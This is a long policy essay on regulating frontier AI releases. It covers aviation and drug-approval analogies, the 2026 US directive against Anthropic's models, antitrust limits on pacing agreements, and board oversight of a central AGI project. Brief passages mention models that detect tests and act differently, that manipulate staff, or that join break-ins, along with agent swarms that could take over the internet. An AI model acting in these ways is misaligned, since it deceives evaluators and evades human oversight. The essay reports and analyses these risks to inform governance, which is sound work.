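A government that can block releases could use that power to hold back a model from a company that had opposed the president, or approve an ally's model in a day. Amodei asks for protection against this but doesn't propose a mechanism, while FRONTIER includes several. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions, and Congress receives a copy. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe, which would rule out some improvised interventions.

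However, the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time, and the Secretary would appoint the official who licenses the verifiers. A commission would spread the power more widely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Even that protection is incomplete, since President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause. Publishing how long each developer waited, and why, would take little effort and make special treatment easier to spot.

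### Aircraft and medicines as models

Amodei compares AI to aircraft because both are valuable and can kill many people if designed or operated badly. The FAA's safety record is mostly good. American passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. But the FAA typically takes five to nine years to approve a new type of aircraft, and it can be slow to approve changes to an existing type too. Boeing first flew the 737 MAX 7 in March 2018, and the FAA still had not certified it at the end of 2025.

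The FAA has only about 1,300 people to certify aircraft and aviation products, so it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. This contributed to its worst recent mistake, approving the first version of the 737 MAX in 2017. The process took five years, but key officials did not know that Boeing had made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful. The software helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fault, if not fixed, could lead to about 15 more over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. An AI regulator could likewise miss a late change to a model or fail to act on its own estimate of the risk.

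Medicines are closer to AI in one respect, because nobody can predict from the design alone how a drug will behave. Companies have to test it on people, and FDA reviewers examine the results. Amodei puts the typical time from entering the regulatory process to approval at seven to eight years. The FDA's own decision is a small part of this, with a target for standard applications of 10 months after accepting them for review. In 2020 Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten estimated the average cost of developing a new drug at $1.3 billion, including failed candidates.

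Even this much testing misses a lot. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn or had received a prominent new warning or another official safety alert. Only three were withdrawn. Problems typically took about four years to emerge. An approval body for AI would therefore need to keep monitoring models after release and have the power to reverse its approvals.

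The FDA also sometimes rejects useful drugs, an error that is harder to see because patients rarely know which drug would have saved them. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm from these rejections against the harm from approving ineffective drugs. They concluded that the usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug was too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lenient for some milder ones. A body reviewing AI systems could likewise accept more risk from a system that designs cancer drugs than from one that writes advertisements.

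Neither agency's timetable would work for AI. At the current rate, time horizons would grow almost sevenfold during a ten-month review, so the model would be obsolete by the time it was approved. The UK's AI Security Institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, which is too little time. A regulator could save time by starting its review during training, as SAFE's embedded evaluators might.

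An approved aircraft or pill stays much the same, and the manufacturer needs permission to change it. But a model's abilities change with the tools people connect to it, so an approval would have to cover a stated use, and the developer would need to apply again if that use changed.

The hardest difference to handle is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which fitted about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Regulators approved the cars, and the fraud began to come to light after researchers measured emissions on ordinary roads. Engineers had written that software deliberately, and other people could find it in the code. With an AI model, there may be no such code and no one who intended the deception. Monitoring real use could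 still help, but only for harms that people can survive and correct.

### Objections to licensing

One of the best arguments against a regulator, which Amodei himself raises, is that officials often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. The people who understand a new model best work for its developer. Officials whose tests are a year out of date may approve dangerous models because the paperwork is complete, and delay safe ones because a form wasn't updated. Industry groups add that sharing more information is also risky. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade association NetChoice warned that compulsory audits could expose trade secrets.

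Governments can fix part of this. Britain's institute has built tests that developers treat as important, and the FDA has handled companies' secrets for decades. Putting the burden of proof on developers also gives them a reason to share what they know. But regulators can't get a dependable test for an AI system's hidden intentions by hiring more people, because nobody has one. The lack of a test limits the developer's judgement as much as the regulator's, so it is not a reason to leave the decision with the developer.

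David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks regulation would mainly help the largest companies. Kahn reports that Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", using fear of AI to win rules that only a company like Anthropic can easily meet. His economic argument is sound. If complying cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 40% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 million. Licensing could also remove open models from the market, and these often keep prices down.

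Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. The Office of Rep. Obernolte, which helped write the original FRONTIER Act, gives the same reason for tying the Act's duties to heavy spending on AI. Such exemptions would protect a company with revenue of $50 million, but would do less for one that was just large enough to be regulated and had to compete with a firm 100 times its size. Kahn argues that regulated industries can stay competitive, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But a restaurant costs far less to start than a frontier developer, so the comparison proves little about an industry with about five leading firms. Publicly funded testing for newcomers would help more. The strongest point in Sacks's favour is that a serious licensing system would stop some developers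 from publishing open weights.

Sacks also predicts long queues of models waiting for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, moves ahead. His point about China overlooks its existing requirement that developers register public AI services before launch. But China's rules do not test for the dangers that American bills cover, so Chinese developers could still gain time on those. How much they gain depends on whether the review comes before a model's release or before its internal use. If an American company can keep using a model for its own research during a one-month review of its release, it loses a month of sales but little technical progress. A month's wait before each internal use is more serious because the delays add up. A company with four new models a year could lose four months, as much as the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate of the leading country's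 advantage. Reviewers could avoid most of that delay by reserving the long checks for models that would work unsupervised. If they cannot keep to such a schedule, Sacks's objection is sound.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that governments should make society more resilient to misuse instead of trying to keep powerful models away from people. A model often can't detect whether an email it is writing will be used for marketing or fraud, but a spam filter or a bank can check for signs of fraud. As training becomes cheaper, more people will be able to build dangerous models without seeking permission. A licensing system may then fail suddenly, after years of people relying on it and neglecting other defences. It may also leave society dependent on a few approved models, so a flaw in one could have widespread effects.

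This argument is convincing for the many harms that a good defence can stop, and defences work whichever country or company produced the model. But defenders need time, because open-source projects have repaired very few of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, and open models match the hacking ability of closed ones within months. A government that blocks a model for three months could use that time to pay people to repair hospital and power-grid software. Without such repairs, the block will probably do little more than delay the same attacks.

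Narayanan and Kapoor would still object to blocking models over catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They are right that guesses about that probability cannot justify sweeping restrictions. The case for a narrow power to block releases is that resilience depends on surviving the first failure, and for a very small number of systems, nobody can yet show that people would survive it.

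## How the US government intervened in releases in 2026

Between June and August 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of new models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to delay the general release of a third. It did this even though Congress had never given the government the power to block releases.

| | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request about GPT-5.6 |
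|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Order signed on 2 June; details settled by 3 August | Issued on 12 June; lifted on 30 June | Preview from 26 June; general release on 9 July |
| Who decided | The director of the National Security Agency chooses which models it covers | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Two White House offices asked, and OpenAI agreed |
| Legal basis | The president's general authority, with no power to compel | Export-control law, in a new and disputed use | None, because it was only a request |
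| Evidence | A classified test of hacking ability | A report from Amazon, and the government's own evaluation, according to a Commerce official | Previews of the model, then government tests |
| Reasons given | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | None in the letter; officials gave some to reporters | General security concerns |
| Appeal | None | A lawsuit on narrow grounds | None |

### A voluntary review

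The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary review for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. The review may therefore happen long before general release.

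The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director decides which models the review covers, using a classified test that measures only hacking ability. The review would not cover a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking.

The order also rules out using this review as authority for compulsory licensing. Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, traces that disclaimer to a dispute in May. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks and other technology leaders called to object. Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later.

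The Commerce Department already had a civilian testing body, CAISI. It had agreements with five large developers and had completed more than 40 assessments by May, some of them on unreleased models. The order moved the main decision to the NSA and gave CAISI's parent agency a consulting role. A week later, according to Tillipman, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order.

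### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, notes that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 beforehand. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the US government had also explicitly approved the release.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy stressed he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told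 Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

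The two sides disagree about why this happened. In an account summarised by Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks also denied any link to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls.

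Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic considered the finding minor and said that other public models could do the same things. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), was unsympathetic. He argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

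Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before Congress in July, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether Kessler's bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

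### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge Americans may send abroad. The department can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has often done this with makers of computer chips and their customers in China, but never as broadly as in June, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

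Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in the letter. One of the rules the letter cited concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the ban covered every foreign national. The second, more basic weakness is that although showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, Fable's users see only its answers and never the model's weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

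The department's best reply is probably that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because the same rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein (2026) is more favourable to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finding its legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Lutnick also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

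The legal doubts were of little practical help to Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review government agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the model's answers are information that the government may not restrict. The department lifted the controls a week later, when they had been in force for less than three weeks, and a court can take months to rule.

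### How the models returned

Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

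Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, became available again first because only vetted organisations, listed in an annex to Lutnick's letter, could use it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", but Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government. Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

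Anthropic also made promises about future models. It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign its own engineers to help them, and provide computing power for their work. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. The draft asks four things:

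- how much the failure adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much skill and effort an attacker would need
- how easily other people could discover it

If Anthropic and officials had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about a score. Instead, Anthropic compared the failure with what rival models could do, and officials never explained their standard.

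### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government was gentler with OpenAI. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to begin by releasing GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the government's first such request to an American company before a release. A source told Axios that officials were concerned because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

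OpenAI had planned a general launch for 26 June but started the limited preview that day instead. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, so the request delayed it by 13 days.

The review focused on what outsiders might do with GPT-5.6. It did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part two days after the release. Neither the executive order nor the directive gave any official a role in approving OpenAI's internal tests.

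The departments had finished designing the voluntary review by 3 August, according to a White House official who gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House invited companies to discuss it the next day. The government had still not published the framework when Adam Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing unreleased models with other governments.

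Both companies have released stronger models since, including GPT-6 Astra in September, and the public cannot tell whether officials had access to them beforehand for 30 days, three days or not at all. The law has not changed either. As of December, the review is still formally voluntary, Congress has not passed any of the licensing bills, and the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June.

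### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump. In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he argues that the administration now sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets them early and decides when companies may release them. He thinks these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reached a similar conclusion within days of the directive.

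In July, Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies", and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

The White House is right about the text of the order, which gives no official the power to refuse a release. But a request is voluntary only if a company can decline it without punishment. In the one clear refusal, if Sacks's account is correct, Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 and received a legal order within hours. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary route. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a rival, but fear may not explain all of its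 cooperation, because it had been working with officials since before the directive.

Tillipman describes a less direct form of pressure. The large developers all want to sell to the federal government, which can favour suppliers that join the review without requiring anyone to join. There is a precedent in a federal programme for checking the security of cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies and soon became a practical condition of selling to them, and Congress later wrote it into law. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of acting against its AI policies.

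The administration has something closer to an informal veto than to "de facto licensing." A licensing system normally gives the applicant a published standard, a decision by a known date, and permission that officials can't withdraw without a reason. The informal veto gives companies the burdens of licensing without those protections. Anthropic says it had the government's approval on 9 June and lost the use of its model on 12 June.

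### Speed and expertise

The government acted about a day after Jassy's call, far faster than the Federal Aviation Administration did over the 737 MAX. Speed is valuable when attackers may already know about a flaw. Officials could also reverse the order completely, because Fable 5 was a hosted model.

If a three-month delay costs $10 billion, as in the earlier example, the order cost about $2.1 billion by taking Fable 5 offline for 19 days. That would be worth it if the order lowered the chance of a $100 billion attack by more than about 2 percentage points. But if Anthropic is right that other models on sale had the same abilities, withdrawing Fable 5 alone barely lowered that chance. Officials needed to compare Fable 5 with its rivals before acting, and they have not shown that they did.

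The best reason to give the government a role in release decisions is that it has knowledge no company has. The NSA knows which foreign groups are trying to break into American networks and what they still find difficult, so it can judge better than a developer whether a model's new ability would help them. But the June directive doesn't prove that this arrangement works, because the warning came from Amazon's researchers and the public evidence for the directive includes no intelligence about foreign attackers.

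It is reasonable for the NSA to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass a published test. Keeping the threshold secret is much harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes having government-funded research centres check the assessments and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the standard while the NSA contributes a secret annex about threats. Either change would let developers know what they have to achieve without telling attackers anything useful.

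### Authority, equal treatment and staff

The administration had no law written for this purpose, so it used export-control law, which fits AI badly. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and Reddie notes that the controls have so far not covered open-weight models. The government could therefore stop a hosted service that Anthropic could switch off at any time, but it might have had no power over published weights. The rules also depend on a user's nationality, which has little to do with the danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the directive would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5.

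A power designed for AI could have avoided these problems. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written from a British perspective, points out that the European Union's AI Act gives officials published powers to demand information and test models. War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, published a proposal for an American review agency whose orders would lapse unless an independent check had confirmed the danger. Anthropic had itself proposed a legal power of this kind, so it objected more to how officials acted than to their intervening.

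Unequal treatment is the most troubling part of the episode. Jassy had warned about every developer's models, but the directive named only Anthropic's, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Two weeks later, officials made only a request to OpenAI about a model they considered comparable to Mythos. The administration can reply that OpenAI cooperated and Anthropic did not. A regulator may sensibly demand more evidence from a company it distrusts, but that distrust doesn't show how dangerous the company's model is.

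Earlier events make a neutral explanation of the June directive harder to accept. In February Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms allowing their use in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. A court temporarily blocked these sanctions, according to the digital rights group EFF. This does not prove that the June directive was retaliation, and Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same. But officials who publish neither criteria nor reasons cannot show that they treated a political opponent fairly, even if they did. Conner also imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, which no published rule would forbid.

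Too few independent people were available to do the checking. Kessler's bureau relied on CAISI for technical judgment, and CAISI had OpenAI's engineers on hand to explain OpenAI's model. Anthropic has promised the government both staff and computing power. This help is useful, but a reviewer that depends on it will struggle to challenge the company that supplies it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the executive order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for designing the tests. A review of "up to 30 days" may be very thin if only a few people are available to do it.

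### Cryptography: a decision about research

The government's next difficult case concerned unreleased models. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing such models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers verify whom they are dealing with. The companies had told the US government first. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat.

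They also said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to make the same move faster. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. Because a body outside both the companies and the US government had checked the claim, the public had better evidence for it than it ever received about Fable 5.

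Telling the government first gave defenders a head start, and withholding the methods made the findings harder for criminals to use. This secrecy disadvantages everyone else who relies on the affected algorithms. A bank in Brazil, for example, can move to the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, but it cannot tell which of its systems most urgently need upgrading.

The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

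None of the usual decision gates would have caught this. The companies had not yet released the models, so a body that approves only releases would have had nothing to review. The danger came from what the models had discovered, which someone could write down and email. The executive order's 30-day review doesn't help either, because it covers access to models and not the publication of results.

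The NSA is well qualified to judge the findings, but it has a conflict of interest. It protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from keeping a weakness secret. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across Britain by exploiting a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly known about for years and kept for its own use. The US government has a procedure for several agencies to decide together whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. It would be better to extend this procedure to discoveries that AI companies report, and to include civilian agencies and outside cryptographers, than to leave the choice to the NSA and two developers.

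*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She writes that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Two companies had just found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could find them too. A short pause could still give defenders time to replace the affected systems, but a long one would leave further weaknesses for someone else to find first, perhaps someone who would not tell any government.

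## Deciding when one company or one country cannot decide alone

If only one of the two companies had paused its cryptography research in December, the other could have kept looking for weaknesses. Any developer that considers waiting faces the same problem. Suppose five developers are each about to deploy a system with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If one developer waits until it has halved its own risk, the total falls only to 8.7%. If all five do, it falls to 4.9%.

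Each developer that waits removes slightly less than one percentage point of risk, whether or not the others wait too. But a developer that waits alone loses customers and staff to its four rivals, who can spend the extra income on their next models, so some of that reduction in risk is lost. If all five wait together, none falls behind the others. Each might therefore sincerely prefer a general delay and still go ahead, and two rival states can be in the same position.

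### The pacing plan

Amodei proposed a solution in his September essay. He wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the July break-ins had shown how a swarm of agents could misbehave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

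Anthropic could start on embedded evaluators by itself, but the later steps of the plan need other people's agreement. Companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked AI progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Nolan reports that these could begin with a ban on AI-assisted work on biological weapons, which would benefit every country. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause in training infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

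The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace in the span of nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had already asked for something similar in a July letter. According to the think tank IFP, the letter called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

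Companies can endorse a slower pace without committing to a date or a limit. On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Those terms are close to the opposite of what the companies had endorsed 17 days earlier.

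David Sacks responded to the call for pacing by saying that the companies are already free to slow down. He is right that no law stops a company from delaying its own models. Anthropic has since put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on Reuters. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Its share price rose by about 8% in early trading, so investors did not seem to think the delay would ruin the company.

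But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that produced four new models a year would go without its newest model's help for 56 days of that year under Anthropic's rule, and for 240 to 360 days under the proposed law. The difference roughly indicates how much longer a company will wait if its rivals must wait too. Sacks's reply is a fair test of sincerity, but it doesn't solve the coordination problem.

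### What competition law lets rivals agree

If companies can't slow down separately, they might agree to slow down together. Under American competition law, courts are suspicious of such agreements. They hold some kinds illegal almost automatically, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output, and judge the rest by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition.

| What rival developers might agree | How American law would probably treat it |
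|---|---|
| To warn each other about security flaws or escaped agents | Usually lawful, if they exchange nothing about prices or product plans |
| To write a common safety test that any company can use | A court would weigh benefits against harm, and probably allow it |
| To release nothing that fails the test | Uncertain, and dependent on whether the rule is stricter than safety requires |
| To train less, or release later, for a fixed period | The riskiest, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |

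Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that people who think competition itself is dangerous must take their case to Congress. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

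On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order to stop, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Public support for the same idea is weak evidence of a binding agreement, but the suit may still make company lawyers wary of any meeting about the pace of development.

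The government has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose structured safety talks instead.

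Companies may not need a new exemption for most safety work. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a competition lawyer, argues that existing law allows more coordination than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, companies that register a joint research project with the government risk paying only the actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, rather than three times that amount. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the four consumers. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, with officials present at the meetings, and giving the participants a defence in court. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during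 the pandemic.

Europe offers companies less legal protection for cooperating. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions from competition law in 2004, so companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. The only relevant guidance that protects common standards between competitors covers sustainability.

A broad exemption would also be dangerous, because rivals can cooperate to delay safety measures as well as to improve them. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI developers with an exemption could agree not to compete on safeguards, or write standards that newcomers can't afford to meet. An agreement would be much safer if officials attended the meetings, the terms were public and it expired after a few months.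 If Congress wants a general slowdown, it can require one, and companies that obey would not need an exemption.

### A board over a single project

A government could also remove the race inside its own borders by putting all the most advanced work into one project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) works out how the United States might control such a project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralising is wise, but identifies one clear advantage, that a single project can set limits without the risk that a less careful American company will ignore them.

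The project would answer to a civilian board of technical experts. The closest precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. It can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department must answer but may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI board binding authority over training a large model at a new scale of computing and over using a model inside the project for particular kinds of research. The members would need specific knowledge of catastrophic AI risks, which many respected machine-learning researchers lack.

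An emergency pause could start with almost anyone:

1. A junior engineer who suspects an extreme and imminent danger contacts a designated colleague, who halts the training run. The colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, so that it cannot manipulate them.
2. Within about an hour, the engineer justifies the halt to separate compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
3. If the danger looks credible, the board and a senior government official hear of it within several more hours.
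4. The board decides whether to extend the pause or let training resume.

The president could also order an immediate halt. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that an employee might call a halt to sabotage the project, but any halt longer than an hour would need senior approval, which limits the damage. If 1,000 employees each caused one needless hour-long halt every two years, the project would lose 500 hours a year, or about 6% of its time.

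Going forward would be harder than stopping. The project's engineers would present a safety case before training begins, after the main phase of training, before any internal use, and each time they wanted to give the model more access. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step, though a simple majority could make decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for very advanced models, and concludes that long pauses are likely.

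The design depends heavily on the president, who would nominate the board and might also be the person most eager to win a race with China. President Trump's dismissal of a nuclear safety commissioner in 2025 suggests that fixed terms alone would not protect members from dismissal. The board would also get most of its evidence from the people whose work it judges, which affects how well any voting rule can perform.

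### How many votes a release should need

Suppose a board has five members and each judges a system wrongly 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them are wrong is

C(5, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(5−k),

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of five. Under majority rule, a dangerous system gets out if three, four or five members are wrong. The chance is 10 × 0.00081 + 5 × 0.00009 + 0.00001, or 0.86%. If a single vote is enough for release, the chance is 41%, as with five developers under the unilateralist's curse. If release requires all five votes, the chance is only 0.001%, but the board then blocks 41% of safe systems.

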